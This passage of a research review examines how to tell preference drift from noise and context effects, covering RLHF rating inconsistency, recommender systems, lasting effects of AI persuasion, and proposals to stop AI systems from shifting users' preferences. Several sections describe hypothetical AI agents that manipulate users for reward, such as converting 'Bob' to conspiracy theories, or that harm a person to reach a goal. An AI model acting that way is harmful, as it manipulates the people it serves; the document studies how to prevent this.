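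Models fitted to a person's choices in two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences stayed the same, because 60 choices are too few to determine the weights exactly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement in an earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, whose main results come from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers simulated a person who always followed the same rules. She gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by choosing whoever had more elderly dependents, and so on. The researchers fitted models to her choices just as they did for the real participants.

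| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the simulated person | 89% |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 80–83% |
| Two different real people, using all their sessions | 73–78% |

Real people's models disagreed in 17–20% of cases, while those of a simulated person whose priorities never changed disagreed in 11%. More than half of the apparent change in real people's priorities would therefore have appeared even if their priorities had stayed fixed. The rest isn't all change either, because the simulated person never made careless mistakes. Occasional mistakes would raise a real person's disagreement rate above 11% even if their priorities never changed.

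The answers need a similar baseline, which repeats within a session could provide. A participant is unlikely to change her moral views in 22 minutes, so if she answers the same pair differently within a session, the difference is probably noise. Any extra disagreement between sessions would need another explanation.

Suppose that on half of her days a woman chooses patient A 90% of the time, and on the other half 60% of the time. Within a session, her two answers disagree with probability 0.18 on the first kind of day and 0.48 on the second, or 33% on average. Across sessions she chooses A 75% of the time, so two answers from different days disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. The gap of 4.5 points is twice the variance of her daily chance of choosing A:

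disagreement between sessions − disagreement within sessions = 2 × variance of the daily chance

Keswani and colleagues don't make this comparison, though their records would allow it, because they pool both kinds of repeat in one figure. Boerstler and colleagues also repeated pairs within sessions in their main study and pooled them. There, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on contested pairs and at most 1% on easy ones.

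A gap between the two kinds of disagreement wouldn't establish drift, since the woman in the example has good and bad days but her average never moves. The baseline, her disagreement within the session, could also be wrong. It will be too low if she recognizes a pair and repeats her earlier answer, and it may be too high if she gets tired towards the end.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median twice, once by how consistent their repeated answers were and once by how well their session models agreed.

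| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more on the fact they cared about most |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more facts |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They went on weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | The weights they gave to the facts changed a great deal |

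Splitting at the median puts about half of the participants in the unsteady group however steady people are in general, so the table doesn't show how common instability is. For the 153 people in the last row, the researchers measured how much the weights moved by adding up the squared changes between consecutive sessions. This total can only grow, so its strong correlation with time (0.74) would appear even if the weights varied randomly around a fixed point.

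The people in the first two rows changed in a more orderly way, but the reason is unclear. They may have got tired and started using a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, as participants in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment on microwave ovens perhaps did. An AI developer should prefer their early answers if they got tired and their later ones if they worked out what mattered, but the choices would be identical either way. People who keep weighing many facts may not have formed a view, or they may believe that a decision about someone's life deserves fresh thought each time.

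Keswani and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit on learning from choices, and want researchers to collect people's reasons as well. Reasons may help, but people don't always report them accurately. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each fact had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers gave scores that differed most from the models fitted to their choices, apparently because they said that many facts mattered but used only a few. When participants ranked the facts instead, this mismatch didn't differ significantly between steadier and less steady groups.

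A program that learned from each participant's own choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. How a developer should respond depends on the cause of the instability. If it is noise, the developer needs more answers from each person, but if it is drift, old answers may have to count for less.

### One greeting, three ratings

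People may take less care when rating a chatbot's answers than when making decisions about a kidney. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF may not express a genuine preference. They propose four categories, each with its own treatment.

| Category | What the rating reflects | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
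| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes | Use it for training |

Their evidence comes from two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. They moved a slider between "terrible" and "perfect", which gave a score from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100.

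In PRISM, one participant said hello and a model replied with a short greeting and an offer of help. The participant scored that same reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify these scores as non-attitudes, because they can't think of a preference that would make the reply terrible on one occasion and perfect on another. Another participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater was thinking about.

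They found 44 such cases, in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

That average can't show how unstable people usually are, because it includes only inconsistent cases. Kirk and colleagues looked at duplicates without requiring inconsistency and found 44 cases (not the same 44 as above) in which a person had rated identical answers to a prompt. The scores differed by a median of one point and a mean of 5.8. People in PRISM agreed with each other much less than with themselves. When different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points.

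Even the small differences may be weak evidence about stability over time. Kirk and colleagues explain that most of their duplicates arose when two related models gave the same answer to one prompt, so the participant saw both together. Ghafouri and colleagues required both answers to come from the same model, but after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants always rated two answers from the same model side by side. Some of the 44 inconsistent cases may therefore be pairs rated together, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions. A person who scores two identical answers 50 and 100 within a few seconds hasn't changed her mind. She may not have read them closely, or may have thought she was supposed to pick a winner.

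The categories also depend partly on the subject of the conversation, because the researchers classified each case by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, and then found that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar content were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same ratings.

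Their broader count of inconsistencies in PRISM may be too high because it includes pairs in which the model's answers differed. Of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, 136 had ratings at least 15 points apart, but the model's answers were the same in only 65 of those. In the other 71, the person may just have liked one answer better.

Nobody rated the same request twice in PluriHarms, so the researchers compared requests with similar meanings. A single researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent. In 71% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing. This looks like a framing effect rather than a change over time, although a rater might disagree that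 the requests were equivalent.

### Are the inconsistent raters really inconsistent?

*Position* reports that for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. If so, a safety system could learn the wrong verdict on almost one request in five because of who happened to rate it.

Without repeated requests, Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of inconsistency. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme:

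inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her scores

A low ratio means that she gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests on the same theme that range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

Suppose two women rate five requests about privacy, from the mildest to the worst, and random sets of scores have a variance of 900 for each of them.

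| | Scores | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 90, 95, 100, 95, 100 | 14 | 0.02 |
| Second rater | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 0.89 |

The first rater thinks nearly any request about privacy is dangerous. The second rater looks far less consistent, though she puts the requests in a sensible order and might give exactly the same scores tomorrow.

People with high ratios also gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65, and the two halves of the group differed by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. They may be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who consider almost everything on a worrying theme very harmful have little room to vary their scores.

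The 18.6% figure also doesn't match the details of the test. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together that makes 28, or 18.7% of the requests, which may be where the published figure comes from.

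Some verdicts were likely to change anyway, because the two halves differed in how strict they were and Li and colleagues had chosen many borderline requests, where a few points can reverse a verdict. Dividing raters by any other characteristic that correlated with strictness might have had a similar effect. Still, the test shows that the choice of raters matters, especially when only five people judge each request.

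Li and colleagues interpret disagreement more hopefully, as evidence that people have different values. Models in their study predicted ratings better when they took account of who was rating, so individual raters seem to follow patterns of their own. But no one rated the same request twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

Planned repeats would help, and they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. At 50 cents per rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Developers can then allow for the noise they find. Kirk and colleagues did something like this with their accidental duplicates, and suggest that one answer should beat another by 5 to 10 points before it counts as better.

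### What recommender systems learned from films

Designers of recommender systems ran into these problems earlier. In 2009, Xavier Amatriain and his colleagues asked people to rate the same films on several occasions and found that many ratings changed, particularly those near the middle of the scale.

Noise of this kind limits how accurate a recommender can appear. If a woman's ratings vary around her usual opinion with a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, a system that predicted her usual opinion exactly would still have a typical error of 0.6 stars. Researchers call this limit the magic barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) estimates it by having people rate the same items five times. More ratings make the estimate more precise but don't lower the barrier, which depends on how uncertain people are. A system whose error is below the barrier can only be fitting noise, so reducing its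 error further is pointless.

A system can sometimes get past a barrier of this kind if it knows something about the day. Yehuda Koren's 2009 model of Netflix ratings broke a viewer's general level of generosity into parts:

level on a given day = long-run average + gradual trend + adjustment for that day

The daily adjustments improved prediction more than the gradual trend did. A viewer might be in a generous mood one evening and give every film an extra half star, or somebody else in the household might be using the account. Once the model has seen a few ratings from that evening, it can predict the others better. But it can't use the adjustment to predict next month's ratings, because next month's moods will be different. Much of the apparent change over time in these ratings was therefore noise shared by ratings from the same day.

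Participants in the kidney study likewise answered repeated questions within a session in the same mood, so repeats on neighbouring days would be a fairer baseline for repeats a month apart. Developers who collect many chatbot ratings from a person in one sitting could also estimate an adjustment for the session, as Koren did for the day.

Recommenders can affect ratings as well as predict them. Gediminas Adomavicius and his colleagues altered predicted ratings before showing them to people, and found that people's own ratings moved towards the false predictions. A system that displays its predictions will therefore seem more accurate than it is, because it has helped to produce the ratings it predicts. If it is then trained on those ratings, its mistakes can persist. Kirk and colleagues guarded against anchoring by hiding the numbers on their sliders, so participants couldn't see or easily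 repeat an earlier score.

### How long does a conversation with an AI affect opinions?

A displayed rating is a weak influence compared with a chatbot that argues back. Several recent experiments have measured people's opinions just after a conversation with an AI and again weeks or months later. Most compare people who had a persuasive conversation with others who didn't. Noise in individual answers largely averages out in large groups, so a difference between the groups that remains at the second measurement is good evidence of lasting change.

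In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a language model for nine minutes on average. In one of the paper's studies, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate shift in opinion remained after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 people five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at follow-up (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of it remained. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate study of charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months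 later.

If a shift in opinion faded at a constant rate, with 39% left after one month, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months. In fact 14% remained, which suggests that most of a shift fades quickly while a small part lasts. However, the two papers covered different conversations, so their results may not be comparable.

Changes in feelings about political opponents faded faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes chatting with a bot, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Immediately afterwards, those who discussed Republicans felt 9.75 points warmer towards them than the other group did. Within a week, only a small part of this difference remained.

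Two smaller experiments found no fading after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation designed to make people more aware of the limits of their knowledge raised their scores by 0.187 points, and that the effect was the same 14 days later. The comparison was imprecise with 400 participants, and the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly half the effect.

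The effect reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) barely grew over two weeks. An index of how far people's moral judgments had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but it also rose after a neutral conversation, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two kinds of conversation therefore went only from 0.107 to 0.128. The later comparison was based on about 45 people and was only just statistically significant.

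The control group also matters because answering a question once can affect the next answer. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether a chatbot and other aids made people in three countries better at judging claims. After a week, none of the aids had a significant benefit across the three countries combined. American participants' apparent lasting improvement came from repetition rather than the chatbot, since people in every condition did better on claims they had already seen in the first session.

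These results make timing important for a developer who learns from users' opinions. Opinions collected straight after a conversation would have included the whole 12.9-point shift, 11 points of which were gone within a year. As with the survey averages, we can't tell from these figures whether everyone kept about a seventh of the shift or one person in seven kept all of it.

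## What does a dynamics model estimate when there is no stable preference?

Designers who want to know whether a system is changing its users usually fit a dynamics model to what the users click, choose or rate. The model gives each user a number at each date, which the designers call her preference. The quantity a model is meant to measure is called the estimand. A ranking of films that a user carried in her head could be the estimand, but if she constructs her choices on the spot, the model will still produce numbers and it is much less clear what they measure.

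Take a woman who uses a streaming service. When a page shows reviews first, she picks a documentary 70% of the time. When it shows clips first, she picks one 40% of the time. In January, 20% of her pages show reviews first, so the share of documentaries among her choices is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46

By December the service has raised the share of review-first pages to 80%, and her documentary share has become

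0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

An analyst who looked only at her picks would find an 18-point drift towards documentaries, although she responds to each kind of page exactly as she did in January. Many models of choice would make the change look even more meaningful. A logit model measures the strength of her preference for documentaries over everything else as the logarithm of the odds that she picks one, which is zero for somebody who picks them half the time. Hers would go from −0.16 to 0.58, so she would appear to have gone from slightly preferring other programmes to preferring documentaries.

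A change in the pages can also hide a real change in the user. Suppose she comes to like documentaries less, and by December picks them only 50% of the time after reviews and 25% after clips. Her documentary share is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, and the analyst would think her preferences had barely changed.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the key challenge for assistants that follow a user's changing preferences as telling stable signal from transient noise. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built on real users' histories, uses a common-sense rule that treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated patterns as a possible sign that the user wants something different. This rule wouldn't help with the documentaries, because the woman's new choices form a repeated pattern.

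### Five things the number could measure

The analyst's number could have at least five different estimands, and each needs different data.

| What the number might measure | Data that would fix it |
|---|---|
| Her tendency to choose one way under a fixed procedure | Many choices on the same kind of page |
| The considerations she draws on | Her reasons in many settings, and knowledge of how she samples them |
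| Her response to each context | Choices on pages that the service varies at random |
| The after-effects of earlier choices | Later choices by people who got different numbers of earlier ones, at random |
| Nothing beyond noise | A comparison with the same choices in shuffled order |

The tendency under a fixed procedure is the easiest to estimate. A hundred independent choices on review-first pages would estimate the woman's 70% to within about 9 percentage points. But this figure doesn't apply even to the clip-first pages of the same service, just as slider values in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment were a poor guide to choices. If the review-first figure fell to 50% and stayed there, her choices after reading reviews would have drifted, but the analyst would have no grounds for a broader claim.

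Economists have a formal theory that assumes almost as little. In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) suppose that a person draws a utility function at random in each period and picks the available option with the highest utility. Her draws can be related over time in any way, whether they are nearly the same from month to month or independent, like noise, so the theory doesn't need a stable preference. But as in other random utility theories, the options on offer must not affect which function she draws, so the theory can't account for decoy effects.

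A store of considerations, as in Zaller's account, would carry over better. The woman might think that documentaries teach her something and also that they are hard work after dinner. Reviews could bring the first thought to mind and clips the second. A new page design would still draw on the same store, and if a bad documentary turned her against the whole genre, that change in the store would clearly be preference drift.

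A researcher can't infer her store of considerations from her choices alone. If she samples three considerations and goes with the majority, choosing documentaries 70% of the time implies that about 64% of the considerations available to her after reviews favour them. If she samples nine, the figure is about 58%. The researcher would have to know how many she samples and how each page affects which ones she recalls.

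Benchmarks avoid this difficulty by inventing the users. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates users whose preferences change after life events, with details based on data from people followed over time. Each simulated user has a definite preference and a known cause for every change, so there is always a right answer, which real users' histories don't provide.

### When the context is part of the preference

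The woman's documentary share is 70% after reviews and 40% after clips, and these two figures describe her response to context. They predict her share for any mixture of the two pages, but not for a page that opens with a friend's recommendation. A lasting change in either figure would be drift, but a change in the mixture of pages would not.

To estimate the two figures, the service has to vary the pages for reasons unrelated to her mood. If it mostly showed reviews on Sunday evenings, when she would have picked documentaries anyway, part of the 30-point gap would be due to the day rather than the reviews. The model of how people choose levels of coverage in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) similarly needs enough variation across contexts to estimate preferences precisely.

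Researchers also have to know which contexts matter. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, point out that researchers often need to know what to look for before they can measure a context effect. Their method finds such effects automatically, as does the one in Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*. Both methods estimate how the set of available options affects choices, so they would not detect an effect of the order of reviews and clips unless somebody had recorded that order and added it to the model.

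Other researchers build the setting into simulated users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), simulated viewers are more likely to enjoy drama at home than elsewhere, while their taste for crime films hardly depends on where they are. This shows that a user model can include context, but it doesn't measure how much context matters to real people.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) estimates that stable differences between people account for only about 27% of the variation in the psychological traits they express. It concludes that context matters two to three times as much as those differences. But *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that the remaining 72–74% includes measurement noise. It writes behaviour as

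Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a person's stable level, s(X) is her response to situation X, and ε is noise. The 72–74% combines s(X) and ε, so "two to three times" is the most that context could account for, and the true figure may be much lower.

Current AI assistants often make the opposite mistake and ignore the situation. *PairPref* (2026) uses pairs of cases with the same user preference and request but different situations, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one. The eight models it tested applied the preference in both cases in 71% to 92% of pairs.

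### After-effects and fitted noise

The estimate might also reflect the effect of earlier choices on later ones. Ann's and Bea's ratings followed the same pattern, but Ann's liking drifted by itself, while Bea's anchor moved only because she kept answering. Each page on a streaming service prompts the user to choose, so the service could test for this effect by showing fewer recommendations to a random group of users.

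After-effects may not carry over to other ways of asking. In the experiments with unpleasant noises, arbitrary starting numbers affected the prices people later gave but not how they ranked the noise against other annoyances. An after-effect that persists still counts as drift, but the service helped cause it by continuing to ask. A designer who treats it as a change the service merely observed understates the service's responsibility.

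Finally, the model may have fitted a trend to noise. An analyst can check by shuffling the dates of a user's choices and refitting the model. If the shuffled record shows as much movement as the real one, there is no evidence of drift, and the trend won't help predict her choices anywhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) applies a similar check to supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables. It compares choices from different times and settings with 100 random reallocations of the same choices and finds signs that context affects what people buy.

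The analyst would not have caught the problem with the documentaries by shuffling the record. The rise from 46% to 64% is real and would disappear from the shuffled record, so it would pass the test. The test can rule out noise as the explanation, but it can't distinguish a change in the user from a change in her pages.

### A penalty for changing people

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalizing recommenders for shifting users' preferences. They assume that each user has a list of numbers, u, which assigns a value to every possible item, and that she chooses by a known rule. In their simulations this is a logit rule, adjusted for how common each kind of item is on the page. A neural network estimates u from a user's past pages and choices, and designers can then simulate how u would change under a recommender they haven't released.

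They compare the simulated preferences with the user's initial preferences and with those she would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random, which they call her natural preference shifts. The penalized recommender optimizes three scores at once, which rate the user's choices by her current, initial and natural preferences.

| Choices rated by | Trained for long-term engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
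|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty greatly improved results on both standards but reduced engagement by 30%. It worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of the users instead of the users themselves.

But those users were simulated too, and the researchers had given each of them a u. This let the researchers check their estimates, but the results don't show what would happen with people who construct their choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about u can predict the same choices, so choices may not identify it. In the simulation, a suitable assumption about the shape of preferences avoided this problem. With real users, researchers couldn't check that assumption against a known u.

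Their choice rule accounts for which items are on the page, but not for whether reviews come before clips. If a designer applied it to the woman who watches documentaries, they could fit her December choices only by changing u. The researchers suggest comparing how well different choice rules predict what users pick. That could reveal the mistake if the service had recorded the page order and somebody thought to try it.

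### Borrowing from psychology

The simulated users followed a theory in which people choose preferences that are convenient for them. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) objected in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that Carroll and colleagues had not discussed whether this theory was relevant to recommenders. They wanted modellers to start from well-known psychological effects, and expressed three such effects as rules for updating a list of preferences.

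One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. After each recommendation, the user's preferences move a fixed fraction, γ, of the way towards the item:

new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

In one model of operant conditioning, preferences move towards items that turn out better than expected and away from items that turn out worse. In a model of hedonic adaptation, preferences return to a fixed baseline whatever the system recommends.

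The rules make different predictions. If a recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, mere exposure draws the user's preferences to one item and keeps them there, while operant conditioning makes them swing back and forth. Curmei and colleagues admit that the psychological studies they reviewed had not shown such swings. They tested all three rules only in simulations.

They say in a footnote that their models treat preferences as "purely evolving instead of formed", so a user has preferences even for things she has never seen. A constructionist would reject that assumption. The psychology they borrow doesn't require it, since seeing a product repeatedly might make good thoughts about it easier to recall without changing any stored value.

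For the woman who watches documentaries, the timing of the change could show whether mere exposure was responsible. If the new pages were responsible and the service introduced them overnight, her share would jump to 64% immediately and drop back as soon as the old pages returned. Mere exposure would take many recommendations to raise or lower her share. But if the service changed the pages slightly each week, her share would rise smoothly under either explanation, and the two would be hard to tell apart.

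### A preference is whatever the method finds

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume much less about what underlies behaviour. They define a person's reward function, which gives a score to everything an AI system might do, as whatever the best available learning method finds when designers apply it to her in her current "cognitive state". That state includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. They doubt that anyone could discover a person's true reward function, if one exists.

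This makes the estimand much like a tendency under a fixed procedure. The same method might infer one reward function from the woman's judgments after reviews and another from her judgments after clips. Carroll and colleagues accept that what counts as a change in reward depends on what the learning method can separate from preferences. They also say that moods and beliefs should generally not count but are very hard to separate out.

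Their main argument works even with such a thin notion of preference. For example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will come to believe them and want more. At first he scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes, he scores each further one at 100. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone totals 30. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step will therefore convert him.

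They compare eight objectives that a designer might use instead. Each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. The most cautious allows a system to act only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except leaving him alone.

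Carroll and colleagues argue that even if a single reward function took his cognitive state as an input, the designer would still have to decide which state's judgment should count. Similarly, adding page order to the model of the woman's choices would let it correctly predict 70% and 40%, but wouldn't determine which page the service ought to show her.

### Removing the motive

Another approach is to remove a system's incentive to change users' preferences, without deciding which preferences are good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to harm deliberately. Their main example is a user's preferences. They train the system to pursue its goal while ignoring any benefit from changing the delicate part.

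They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent would have to push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

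In a simulated recommender, the objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations affected them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if a system that isn't trying to influence preferences is unlikely to harm them by accident. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects the objective relies on, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator.

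The method requires a causal diagram that separates preferences from everything else. In the documentary viewer's case, the service chooses a page, the page affects her choice, and her choice earns the service its reward. None of this passes through a change in her preferences, because her responses stay at 70% and 40%, so the service would keep its full incentive to show reviews first.

This would be easier to see if the designers included "she sees reviews first" in the diagram. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that, under its definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram contains a path from its decision through that outcome to its reward. The added outcome would lie on such a path, so the designers would have to decide whether the service may use page order to influence her.

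### Penalizing a system for noise

A measure of influence can count ordinary fluctuation as manipulation. Suppose a user is in the mood for documentaries on a random half of her evenings and for comedies on the other half, whatever the service does. A programme that suits her mood is worth 1 to her and one that doesn't is worth −1. The service offers both every evening and she picks the one she feels like, so each choice scores 1 by her preferences at the time.

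Now apply the 2022 measure and rate the same choices by her natural preferences, from simulated evenings with a random recommender. Her simulated mood matches her real one only half the time, so the choices score 0 on average. The measure finds a gap of 1, out of a possible 2, although the service had no effect on her. A service that offered nothing but comedies would score 0 by both standards and show no gap. As a warning sign, the measure would point to the wrong service. (The full training objective also rewards engagement, so it would still favour the service that offers both.)

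Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on influence that has a related problem. They would measure the distance between a user's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline, and cap the sum of these distances over time. Because distances are never negative, errors add up instead of canceling out. For example, designers might estimate a user's documentary share each month from 25 choices with the system and 25 without. If the true share were 50% in both cases, the two estimates would still differ by 11 points on average by chance. Over a year, that adds up to about 135 points of apparent influence.

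Pooling the choices of 1,000 users would cut the monthly error to about a third of a point. But pooling can hide influence, because a system that pushed half its users towards documentaries and half away from them would leave the average unchanged. Designers could instead measure the same gap between two groups of users whom the system had treated identically, and subtract it. Psychologists use control groups in a similar way to correct for noise in studies of choice.

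### Clearing a system that steers

The opposite error is to clear a system of blame because it changed nothing lasting. Suppose the analyst learns about the page order and compares only choices made with the same order. The woman's figures are still 70% and 40%, so the analyst correctly concludes that her preferences haven't drifted. Kanwal and Tran suggest a similar comparison when nobody can observe preferences directly, based on what people would do in a fixed decision context.

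But the service has still changed what she watches. She now picks 18 more documentaries in every 100 choices, and the service may have arranged this because documentaries are cheap to license. If only changes to her preferences matter, the service can steer her this way without limit. Steering can do harm even when it doesn't affect later choices. Someone who buys an expensive subscription because of how a page presented it has still spent the money, even if she would respond to the same page in the same way tomorrow.

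An analyst can report drift and steering separately. Suppose that by December she picks documentaries 75% of the time after reviews and 45% after clips. Her overall share would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.69, which is 23 points higher than in January. The change in pages would have raised her share by 18 points even if she had responded as she did in January, so 18 points are steering and the other 5 are drift.

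Kanwal and Tran's framework can represent this distinction because it models the AI's actions separately from how the interaction presents information, frames options or asks for input. But their cap on influence applies only to the user's preferences, so a service that changed the page order and left her responses alone would stay within it.

### Isn't it enough to predict?

A designer might reply that a model can be useful even if it doesn't measure a real preference. A town can plan its water supply using an average of 2.4 people per household, even though no household contains 2.4 people. A preference score could likewise help a service predict what a user will watch, and the service can check those predictions without settling whether the preference is real.

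This reply is good as far as prediction goes. A model that ignores page order will predict the woman's choices well while the mixture of pages stays the same, and a model that includes page order will keep predicting them well when the mixture changes. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could drop preferences and define their measures in terms of behaviour, but would then lose the preference structure.

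The reply even covers some claims about what would have happened otherwise. The model predicts that the woman would still be picking documentaries 46% of the time if the service had kept reviews first on 20% of pages. Nobody can observe that for her, but the service could leave the pages unchanged for a random group of similar users and see what they pick.

A dynamics model's predictions don't establish what a user would have wanted, even if they are accurate. Suppose she would pick documentaries 40% of the time with clips on every page, 70% with reviews on every page, and 55% with a coin flip deciding which each page shows. A designer who called 55% her natural preference would be treating the coin flip as more authoritative than the other two designs.

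Carroll and colleagues would ideally ask how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and absorb everything on offer, and they use random recommendations as a rough substitute. But even a user who saw everything would have to see the options in some order. If that order affected what she picked, the ideal question would have no single answer either.

Even a model that predicted people perfectly would not show whether a change in their preferences is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now, but once she has exercised she will be glad of the nudge and want more. Her scores, and the way they change, are exactly the same as Bob's, so the model can't distinguish the two cases, even though many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

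## What could replace the search for a true preference?

A designer who can predict both Bob and Diana still needs a standard for deciding which of them to leave alone. The usual standard in economics is to give people what they prefer, but that is little help when their preferences depend on how they are asked. Economists have proposed several replacements, and AI researchers have recently added their own. Each defines drift differently, and drift is easier to measure under some definitions than others.

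### Correcting people's mistakes

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug each and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students whether they would rather have a mug or various sums of money. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12.

Many behavioural economists would take a gap like this as a sign that someone made a mistake. They would try to work out what each student would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, and count that as what she really wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

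Purification is sometimes easy. Energy companies sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, but we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this example but point out that no similar assumption settles the value of a mug, since the sellers may have valued it too highly or the choosers too little.

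Their main argument uses a character called SuperReasoner. Joe, an ordinary man, goes to a cafeteria and takes either the cake or the fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is at the front without making any error of reasoning. In that case, removing Joe's mistakes would not make his choice depend any less on the display.

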